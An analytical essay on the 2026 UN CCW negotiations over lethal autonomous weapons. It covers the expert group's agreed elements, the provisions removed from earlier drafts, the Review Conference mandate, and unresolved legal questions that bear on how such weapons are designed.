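In 2019 the parties endorsed the eleven guiding principles, including the one on retaining human responsibility, which Work (2021) singles out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. Under other principles, states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, developers should assess risks and guard against hacking, and policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. Most of the principles restate existing law or recommend good practice, and none is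 precise enough for an engineer to use as a specification. For example, developers should reduce risks, but the principles don't define an acceptable level of risk.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more ambitious mandate, asking it to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus. Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a single draft that he revised as delegations commented. He later told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the group had spent 30 days in formal session over three years. Delegations worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was, so any of them could reopen any sentence in the final week.

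On the last day, a Friday, the Chair "stopped the clock" and asked delegates to return at 7:30 p.m. to finish. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreed elements are in the conclusions of the group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. They are not a treaty, as France and Portugal had reminded other delegations that week.

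### Which weapons count

Paragraph 25 of the report describes these weapons as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". To fit this description, the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by a person operating it. Engineers can use the paragraph to check whether the other elements apply to what they are building, but it imposes no duties.

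The first part of this wording was new. The provisional text of November 2024 used "integrated combination". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, used "functionally integrated combination", and Sari (2026) quotes a later version that still referred to "functionally integrated technological components".

In an October 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari argues that the dropped phrase was useful because it covered only components that a weapon needs to operate. Under that phrase, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said that "operating together" meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

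Sari doubts this. Engineers design a launcher to fire a particular missile, but the parts of a modern network can cooperate more loosely. One sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may strike. A different set of parts may carry out the next strike, so it may be impossible to list the components of the "system" in advance. The word "capable" widens the description further. Read literally, it could cover a sensor merely because the sensor could contribute to an autonomous strike, and states party to Additional Protocol I might then have to review that sensor as a weapon. Sari does not think a wide description is necessarily a flaw, but he objects that states may not have intended this result, and he expects the question to return in any negotiations.

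His argument about the wording is convincing. One government could cite the Chair's explanation to leave out the weather station, while another, relying on the same consensus, could cite the text to include a sensor that is no more essential.

### The Chair's two explanations

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the Chair put two understandings of paragraph 25 on record, according to the United Nations transcript. The first was that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the lethal manner of engagement, and that a system's purpose or primary function makes no difference. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A navy therefore could not exclude a missile-defence gun on the grounds that it was built to hit missiles, if the gun could also shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself.

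The second understanding concerned the expression "specific group of targets". A weapon can still fit the characterisation if people give it a set of potential targets or the characteristics of such targets. It falls outside if the people planning or carrying out the attack have already determined the specific target or group of targets. The Chair explained that a specific group is one those people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets is not a specific group if the weapon determines which objects in it to strike.

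Suppose one commander watches six tanks halt in a wood and sends a loitering weapon against those six, while another sends an identical weapon to find any tanks in the surrounding area. Only the second use fits the characterisation. The Chair's distinction determines which weapons the elements cover, and a covered weapon can still be lawful. The distinction resembles the one at issue in the older dispute over whether a class of targets can be a "specific military objective", but it does not settle that dispute.

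Delegations also disagreed about when people must have made the choice. In a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate argued that people have made the critical judgement once they determine specific targets, and asked to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. Britain and the United States had proposed wording on the timing of the attack or the circumstances of engagement. If the first commander's weapon reaches the wood twenty minutes later and detects seven vehicles, it is unclear from the Chair's example whether the seventh belongs to the group.

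The two understandings are also hard to combine. The first depends on what a machine can do, and the second on what people did before a particular attack. Under the second, the same loitering weapon could fall within the characterisation in one attack and outside it in the next. A designer who does not know how an army will use the weapon would be safer assuming that the elements apply.

No delegation objected to either understanding when the Chair invited comments. If states later turn the elements into a treaty, lawyers could cite the Chair's explanations as evidence of what the text meant, but they would carry less weight than the text itself.

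### What the drafts lost

The December draft contained more restrictions than the final report, and the June and July 2026 drafts added others that were later removed. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compared the June draft with the published report and found that most of the provisions below had been removed. The provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature had been removed even earlier, as the ICRC complained in August.

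| Provision | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Yes | Yes | No |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use only against "military objects" | Yes | Gone by July | No |
| A limit on the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | No |
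| No significant change to mission parameters without a person's involvement | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new review after significant modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | Yes | No |

The December draft's limit to "military objects" was ambiguous. The law already confines attacks to military objectives, so the limit added something only if it meant military objectives by nature, which is how the ICRC read it. On that reading, the limit was the closest the drafts came to specifying what a target profile may contain, because a designer could have listed military equipment and excluded everything else.

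Some delegations tried to stop the cuts. On 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland called the revised draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. More provisions were cut before the report was complete, and neither country blocked the report.

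### The prohibitions

The December draft prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. It also banned weapons that by nature are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any others that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. These bans restate existing law. They give engineers little help, because a ban on attacking civilians includes no method for recognising them. The Chair similarly described the adopted elements as an affirmation that IHL applies, together with related prohibitions and regulations.

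States disagreed more about the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Hankyoreh 21 reports three positions from the final week. Austria's delegate said that the provision fully reflected existing law and that nobody had objected to it since it was added to the draft. The American delegate called it redundant because another provision already required states to use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Israel's delegate wanted to keep only the word "limited". In Israel's view, IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects.

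The wording of Article 51 of Additional Protocol I gives Israel's reading some support. It bans attacks with means whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, and does not mention anticipating those effects. Austria's reading is also reasonable, because a commander can hardly limit effects without some idea of what they will be, and proportionality depends on the harm an attacker should expect.

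The choice could matter for a weapon that changes its own behaviour. Suppose a commander can confine it to a square of farmland for two hours but cannot predict what it will strike there. The commander might argue that these limits are enough if the law requires only limits, but they would not be enough if it also requires the commander to anticipate the weapon's effects. Deleting the provision let all three governments accept the report and keep their own views of the law.

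The December version of the provision on making and transferring weapons said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. This went further than the rules on attacks, which govern what armies do with weapons in war. The Chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He removed the paragraph and suggested that future negotiations might take it up. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia said it would have welcomed a reference to the risks of transferring these weapons.

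### Control and human judgement

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that autonomous weapons are used lawfully. Pakistan had explained the two terms in September 2025, according to Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions, for instance by launching, stopping or redirecting an attack.

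The final text reorders the words as "control and human judgement". The change could matter because "human" no longer clearly describes "control". Portugal, Pakistan and other states preferred the old order, and their side feared that the new one might allow control by a machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old order, but its delegate accepted the new phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

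A state can argue that this phrase adds nothing to the law, even though no treaty uses it as a general requirement for weapons. The elements call for control and judgement to ensure compliance with existing law, which could mean only as much of either as that law already requires. Türkiye took that position before adoption. The phrase therefore cannot settle how much supervision a loitering weapon needs, because states already disagree about how much the law requires.

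The measures listed under the phrase are more useful to an engineer. The December draft suggested restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A timer can enforce the limit on duration, satellite navigation can enforce the limit on area, and a counter can enforce the limit on engagements. The draft gave no figures, so the user would still have to choose them. The final report omits the limit on engagements, which would have been the simplest to program. That limit might have helped in a case like the ten radars, where each strike is proportionate by itself but the series is not.

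Engineers could also have implemented the provision on mission parameters, the target conditions and operational limits that people set in advance. Under the June draft, a weapon could not make material changes to these unless a person made or approved the change. A designer could comply by locking the settings so that only an authorised person could alter them, and an inspector could test the lock. The provision would have stopped the software from overriding the commander's legal judgement, but it would not have made the original settings lawful.

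Delegates probably removed the ban on changing mission parameters, or rewrote it beyond recognition, very late, on the evening of 4 September. That afternoon, Türkiye's delegate was still interpreting what paragraph 36(d) meant for mission parameters, but Hankyoreh 21 found no such ban in the published report.

### Reviews and tests

The elements call for legal reviews of new autonomous weapons. This largely restates Article 36 for parties to Additional Protocol I. It could have created a new expectation for other states, but on 3 September the Chair changed the wording to allow for differences in national obligations. The December draft also encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Neither provision sets out when a reviewer should reject a weapon.

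The deleted provision on modifications was more specific. Under the December text, states were to review any change that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. An engineering team could have put that condition into its procedure for software updates, though it would have had to decide what counts as significant. With the provision deleted, the ICRC and the United States still disagree over whether existing law already requires such reviews.

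IHL contains no separate duty to test weapons, although a commander who knows nothing about a weapon's performance will struggle to use it lawfully. States could therefore add something practical by agreeing on testing. The December draft asked them to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects, partly through realistic simulations. The July draft, according to the ICRC, required tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Neither draft set a minimum standard of performance, so a laboratory that found a detector wrongly marked one civilian truck in a hundred could not use either text to decide whether that was good enough.

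On 3 September the Chair softened the requirement that people understand the weapon, because he thought this was difficult to ensure. States would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". When he presented the adopted report a few days later, he said that its measures for reducing risk were based on a similar requirement. A manufacturer could meet such a requirement by supplying clear manuals and test results, even if the officer who activates the weapon has not read them.

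The argument over predictability and explainability took up much of the final week. The June draft called on states to ensure that they could sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain how an autonomous weapon works. Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already common in AI and robotics and offered definitions suited to weapons. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them.

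Türkiye called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Italy defended traceability and explainability as ways to find bias and prevent unintended strikes. The Chair tried to keep the paragraph by clarifying its terms, but none of the four words appears in the published report.

The objection that the terms are unclear is weak for traceability. An engineer could use the Nottingham definition to specify a data recorder, and a loitering weapon could transmit its record before it destroyed itself. The objection is stronger for explainability, which the same speaker defined as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. That definition leaves open who must understand them and how well. States could have kept traceability and dropped explainability.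 Moon A-young of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace organisation that followed the Geneva talks, told Hankyoreh 21 that the deletions weaken the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

### Is the text enough to start negotiations?

In its August working paper, the ICRC called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. It also listed provisions that delegations had to preserve, including the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, the detailed measures on human control, and the requirements of predictability and traceability. The group later removed or weakened several of these, so the ICRC's endorsement of the July draft does not automatically extend to the final report.

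Others reached a similar conclusion about the final version. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), criticises the report for not fully reflecting the progress in the talks, but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that the outcome was well below its expectations, and blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted the elements to be the basis for a negotiating mandate.

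A text can give negotiators an agreed structure to add to and still lack the detail an engineer needs to design a weapon that follows it. The ICRC proposed two additions, the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature, and argued that without them the text would do little more than restate IHL. Engineers could implement both much more easily than "control and human judgement", because they could exclude target profiles that represent people and limit the rest to recognised types of military equipment.

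The expert group did not recommend either addition. It asked the CCW's November Review Conference to endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and to decide by consensus how to continue the work.

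## What do states still dispute?

At the CCW's seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, states endorsed the elements that the expert group had adopted in September, but they could not agree to negotiate a treaty from them. They gave the group two more years to write an instrument and postponed deciding whether it should be binding.

### The proposals and the outcome

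Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW, a framework to which states attach protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven proposed no specific prohibitions. Negotiators would have started from the September elements.

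Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, compares the proposals with the result.

| Proposal | Document | Deadline | Meeting days |
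|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By long-standing practice, observers such as the European Union may speak at these meetings, and diplomats had expected Russia to object, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), published the day before. A similar Russian objection had forced the parties to hold their 2024 meeting informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due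 to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). This time they never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Delegates bargained over the mandate behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument of binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was removed.

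At about 2 a.m., the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group must write an instrument that sets out how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. This mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which only required the group to formulate elements of an instrument. But supporters of a treaty will need consensus twice, first in the group and then among the parties.

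### The case for a protocol

By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Jurist. Austria gave the best argument for a binding instrument at a preparatory meeting in September, where its delegate warned, according to the United Nations transcript, that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. States already interpret the law differently on points that affect design, such as when an attack begins and whether a modified weapon needs a new review. A common text could settle these points in a way that separate national policies cannot.

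New Zealand added that a binding instrument would create common obligations and last longer. Common obligations matter because an army has more reason to limit its own weapons if its opponent has accepted the same limits. Mexico and Ireland argued that further discussion would only repeat the last ten years. The weakness of the seven-state proposal is that a protocol containing only the September elements would add very little to what IHL already requires. The seven states were relying on negotiators to restore the provisions that delegations had deleted.

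France, Germany and Britain take different positions between the seven and the opponents of a treaty. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper for 44 states that were ready to negotiate within the CCW. France and Germany joined it, but Britain did not. At the September meeting, France said the next mandate could be for negotiations but offered to work on any mandate that could win consensus. It also named the gaps it wanted to fill: reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, testing, and accountability in practice. Germany called for "a meaningful instrument" without specifying its legal form.

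Britain, one of the six allies behind the American draft articles, asked for a mandate that would preserve the September consensus and draw on military and technical experts. The argument for this caution is that a modest rule the main military powers follow may protect more civilians than a strict one they ignore. This is a good argument for patience, but following it lets the most reluctant power decide how long everyone waits.

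### The case against new binding law

The United States has long held that existing law is enough. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) called the law of war "a robust and coherent system of regulation". A senior diplomat quoted in Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) said the US position had hardened in the six months before September 2026. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support.

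In a 4 November paper, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. Breaking Defense (2023) describes an older American argument that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it.

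Guidelines would have been only slightly faster than a treaty. The CCW's last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, took three years to enter into force after states adopted it in 2003. On the same schedule, a protocol finished in 2028 would bind its first members in 2031. The United States wanted until the end of 2029 for the first version of its guidelines, a year or two earlier. The argument that guidelines are easier to revise is stronger, because amending a treaty is slow and a badly chosen technical limit could outlast the technology it was written for.

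Russia told the September meeting that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to have humanitarian advantages, and an early ban could prevent some of those advantages. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. One army could then require an operator to watch each strike while another treats the original launch order as enough control, and both could claim to meet the same requirement.

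The United States and Russia both oppose a treaty, but they wanted different things from the group. The United States wanted it to produce a written text and set up subgroups to work out in more detail how international humanitarian law applies. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

China made only a short statement in September, supporting the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. These are lethal, work without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the circumstances or target, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, the ban covers only weapons with all five features, so a designer could exempt any weapon by adding a stop command.

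Because this class is so narrow, every major power might agree to ban it, and states could widen it later. But hardly any army would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of the target, and IHL already forbids weapons that nobody can direct. The ban would not cover the loitering weapon, because its search ends after two hours.

India asked for enough time to keep deliberating and for a forum where states could compare how they apply the elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, so it has reason to fear a treaty that a rival might decline to join. That concern explains why India wants the military powers included, but it is not an argument against any particular rule.

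Israel told the same meeting that the elements do not prejudge the nature of any instrument and "should be viewed as such". Its earlier objection to the word "anticipated" suggests that it is wary because diplomats can make a legal duty stricter by restating it in new words, without openly deciding to. A state that often fights has more to lose from such a change, but its caution also protects ambiguities that it finds useful.

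### Which disputes would change a weapon?

A ban on targeting people would change what autonomous weapons do more directly than anything else under discussion. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "by design or in practice". Suppose a loitering weapon seeks the heat of vehicle engines but sometimes dives at soldiers around a campfire. A ban covering only weapons designed to target people might not apply to it. Under Türk's wording, its designers would also have to test whether people can trigger it.

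States that resist this ban can point to an outpost facing an infantry assault at night, where an autonomous gun might save the defenders. Careful wording could not satisfy both sides, because a treaty would either allow the gun to fire at people or prohibit it. The November mandate does not mention such a ban, though the group could take it up when it considers whether the law needs developing.

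States disagree about whether "control" adds anything to "judgement", and the answer may affect a weapon's design. A loitering weapon needs no radio link if judgement before activation is enough. If control means that someone must be able to intervene after activation, the weapon needs a link and an instruction to stop searching when the link fails.

States still disagree on whether a person must be able to stop each strike, though they have moved closer on using the term "human control". In earlier talks, Russia and the United States objected even to references to human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures to prevent the development*. By September 2026, Russia called control important, and the United States described the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances", but neither had accepted a requirement that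 a person be able to stop each strike.

States dispute whether existing law is enough, but in general terms this is mostly a question of legal form rather than of how weapons should behave. The United States and Russia both think existing law suffices, but that shared view does not determine how either should build a weapon. The dispute affects design only when someone names a particular duty, such as the deleted duty to anticipate a weapon's effects. Even then, whether diplomats call the duty old or new law makes no difference to the engineer.

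The clearest dispute about form is whether a text should be legally binding. Engineers would write the same software for a limit on area whether it came from a guideline or a treaty, but a government could drop a guideline overnight and send its weapons an update. To leave a CCW protocol, a state must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over. The legal form would therefore affect how long a limit lasts, and would matter most during a war.

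States might accept more precise limits in a document that does not bind them, which would be a good reason to prefer one. The September talks are evidence against this, since the elements were not binding and delegations still deleted the limit on engagements and the traceability requirement. But the talks were not a fair test, because delegations knew that treaty supporters hoped to turn the elements into law. The United States could strengthen its case for a non-binding document by proposing one with actual limits.

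### What consensus does to a text

Consensus in the CCW means that no party formally objects, so any one of the 128 parties can limit the text to what it already accepts. Suppose each party has a 99% chance of accepting a particular provision, and the parties decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Most such provisions would therefore fail, even though nearly every party accepted them.

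States do not decide independently. They follow allies and accept sentences they dislike in return for ones they want. Few like to be the only country objecting. These pressures help explain how the group agreed on anything in September. They also push delegates towards phrases that each government can interpret for itself, such as "elaborate an instrument", because vague wording is easier to accept than a concession.

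The consensus rule also favours states that are content with the present law. If talks fail, IHL remains as it is, which is roughly what Russia wants and what Austria is trying to change. Either country can veto a text, but Austria gains nothing by blocking a weak one unless it can negotiate elsewhere. Because of this imbalance, the treaty's supporters made one concession after another on the last night of the conference to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement.

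A state that could simply decline to join a CCW protocol still has reason to veto it, because a protocol adopted by most members would affect outsiders too. Other governments could cite it as evidence of what the law requires, allies might refuse to take part in operations that breach it, and voters might ask why their country had stayed out.

### Inside the CCW or elsewhere

The main reason to accept the consensus rule is that it keeps the military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the CCW. The United States also values the expert group because delegations regularly include military and technical specialists, who can tell diplomats whether a proposed limit would work. Even South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject to another forum.

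Singapore's delegate said many would regard a binding instrument as the "gold standard", but that it would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. If the aim is to regulate the armies that have these weapons, a treaty that excludes those armies would do little to achieve it.

Some of the treaty's supporters have stopped waiting for the CCW. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to act outside it. They could negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text, or in a separate conference of willing states. Panama pointed to a third route, within the CCW. Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, and in September 70 of the 128 parties wanted negotiations. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner" as the original Convention,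 which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would probably claim a veto there too.

The history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, shows what can go wrong with each choice. In 2008 a group of states agreed to ban them through a treaty outside the CCW, and more than a hundred have since joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not. The United States backed a binding but weaker protocol inside the CCW. That protocol would have immediately prohibited more than two million of its own cluster munitions, according to American statements collected with the United States' *Opening Statement at the 14th Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The negotiations collapsed in 2011, largely because members of the 2008 treaty rejected a text that would have permitted newer models.

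The members that refused a CCW protocol on cluster munitions could do so because they already had a treaty banning them. This left a clear rule for the states that had joined the treaty and no new limit for the states with the largest stocks. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is bound by the ban, have since used cluster munitions against each other. A CCW protocol might have removed many old weapons from American stocks, but it would also have given the newer ones legal approval.

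A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much more precise than any rules the CCW is likely to produce. Its members could prohibit target profiles that represent people and require a working stop command, without needing Russia's agreement. They could also influence countries that stayed out. If Belgium joined such a treaty and the United States did not, a Belgian officer in a NATO operation could refuse to activate an American weapon that targets people, and Belgian factories might have to stop supplying parts for it. But the treaty would not stop an American or Russian commander from using such a weapon.

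Supporters can prepare that alternative while the expert group works, and a credible one would give them more bargaining power than they had in November. The CCW may still produce something useful by 2028 on narrower questions, such as when states must review modified weapons. France and the United States both asked for more work on these reviews in September, although they want different kinds of mandate.

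## What does the law leave unsaid?

Further talks could make vague rules more precise, but some questions have no rule to clarify. "Not excessive" is vague because every state accepts the rule but competent lawyers disagree about particular cases, so designers have to choose a reading of it. When no rule addresses a matter at all, designers have to invent the instruction.

Few questions fall entirely outside the law, because the duty of constant care applies to almost everything an army does. But that duty is too broad to settle how much danger a machine should accept before it fires or how often a detector may be wrong.

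### A machine with no life to lose

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter and feared for their ship. An uncrewed ship could have waited longer to identify the aircraft, because waiting would have risked only the ship.

International humanitarian law does not specify how much risk soldiers must take to spare civilians, let alone how much a machine must. Military orders fill part of the gap. American rules of engagement from 2005 allow force against an imminent threat to designated property as well as to people. Those rules could cover a robot, but they do not specify how certain the threat must be before the robot fires to protect itself. Türkiye's reading of the 2026 elements also leaves room for weapons that protect themselves within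 limits a person has authorised.

Suppose an armed robot guards a road, and a car speeds towards it and ignores its warning lights. Half of such cars carry bombs. If the robot fires at 100 of them, it stops 50 attackers and kills the civilians in the other 50 cars. If it always holds fire, the army loses 50 robots, and if four soldiers are beside the robot each time, 200 soldiers could also die. Under Norway's manual, doubt about a target is weighed against the consequences of not attacking. Firing should therefore require more certainty when the robot is alone than when soldiers are beside it, but this approach does not determine how much more.

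Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, considers it an advantage that robots do not need to protect themselves, because they can hold fire when a target is uncertain. The duty to take feasible precautions supports his view, because waiting longer or moving closer to look becomes feasible when no soldier is at risk.

No army will accept unlimited losses, though. If a robot never fires first, attackers will learn to approach it in civilian cars, and they may capture its weapons and software. Governments value machines less than crews. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But that was a political decision about one incident, so it doesn't give a designer the general instruction they need.

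### When a weapon changes its own settings

Some lawyers consider weapons that keep learning to be indiscriminate. But even a weapon that isn't indiscriminate may change its own settings during a mission, and international humanitarian law regulates the strikes that follow but not the change itself.

Suppose the loitering weapon has found no tanks after an hour, so its software lowers the required match with the target profile from 95% to 80%. In Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. Under that rule, the weapon would have to keep the 95% threshold or contact its operator.

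Israel proposed forbidding only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL" (international humanitarian law), according to a United Nations transcript. It argued that lawful updates may occur within limits people set beforehand. Under this wording, the weapon could lower its threshold over empty farmland but not over a road full of refugees, and somebody would have to program it to recognise the difference. The published report no longer reserves such changes for humans, so designers have no agreed rule on whether a weapon may make them itself.

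Delegates also disagreed about whether a judgement made before activation can cover what happens later. Norway argued that it sometimes cannot, because constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. It supported an Irish proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgements while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible when an air defence system has only seconds to respond. Norway replied that people need this capacity only when the law requires a judgement. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, since a commander may take every care and still have no means of restraining the weapon.

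### Weapons that react to one another

The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Blycha and colleagues add that a military system may operate alongside allied systems, without communications and too fast for a commander to intervene. Financial markets have already had a mild version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another.

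The UN Charter governs when states may use force, and international humanitarian law governs how they fight, but neither contains a specific rule on how two countries' machines should behave towards each other. For example, two hostile navies could be patrolling the same strait with uncrewed boats in peacetime when one boat switches on its targeting radar. If software on the other side classes this as the start of an attack and fires, nearby boats could return fire. Each navy's lawyers might have approved their own side's response as self-defence.

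It may even be unclear whether a war has begun. According to the ICRC's 2016 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, force resulting from a mistake does not start an armed conflict. But if an autonomous weapon's software did exactly what its designers intended, a government will struggle to call the resulting attack a mistake.

A simple model shows why the enemy's software matters. Let *r* be the average number of return shots that each shot provokes. If *r* is below 1, a single mistaken shot leads to an average total, counting the first shot, of

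1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

The total is two shots when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a limit, and the exchange may continue until people stop it or the weapons run out. A navy cannot calculate *r* from its own software alone, because *r* also depends on the enemy's secret software.

A navy can still lower *r* by limiting how many shots a boat may fire before a person authorises more. In September 2026 Norway called such limits "a very practical way" to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent. The final report omits the limit on engagements.

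### Who is responsible when nobody intended the strike?

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. American investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people without bringing criminal charges.

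Some strikes are therefore already unlawful even though no one is guilty of a crime, and autonomous weapons could make such strikes more common. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, explains that a machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires. If a loitering weapon killed the passengers of a civilian bus, for example, prosecutors would have to look at the people who used it.

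| The commander's state of mind | Likely criminal responsibility |
|---|---|
| Wanted to kill the passengers | War crime |
| Knew that the weapon was practically certain to hit a civilian bus | Probably a war crime |
| Knew of a serious risk and launched anyway | War crime under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, probably not before the International Criminal Court |
| Did not know of the risk but should have | Normally no war crime, though national military law may punish negligence |
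| Took all reasonable care | None |

Recklessness, in the middle row, is the hardest case for autonomous weapons, because anyone who activates one accepts some risk of a wrong strike. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute, however, generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have set the standard close to certainty.

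Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply when an autonomous weapon causes harm and no subordinate has committed a crime. Devitt cites a 2022 analysis by Rain Liivoja and colleagues that found no conclusive legal answers on the command of autonomous systems.

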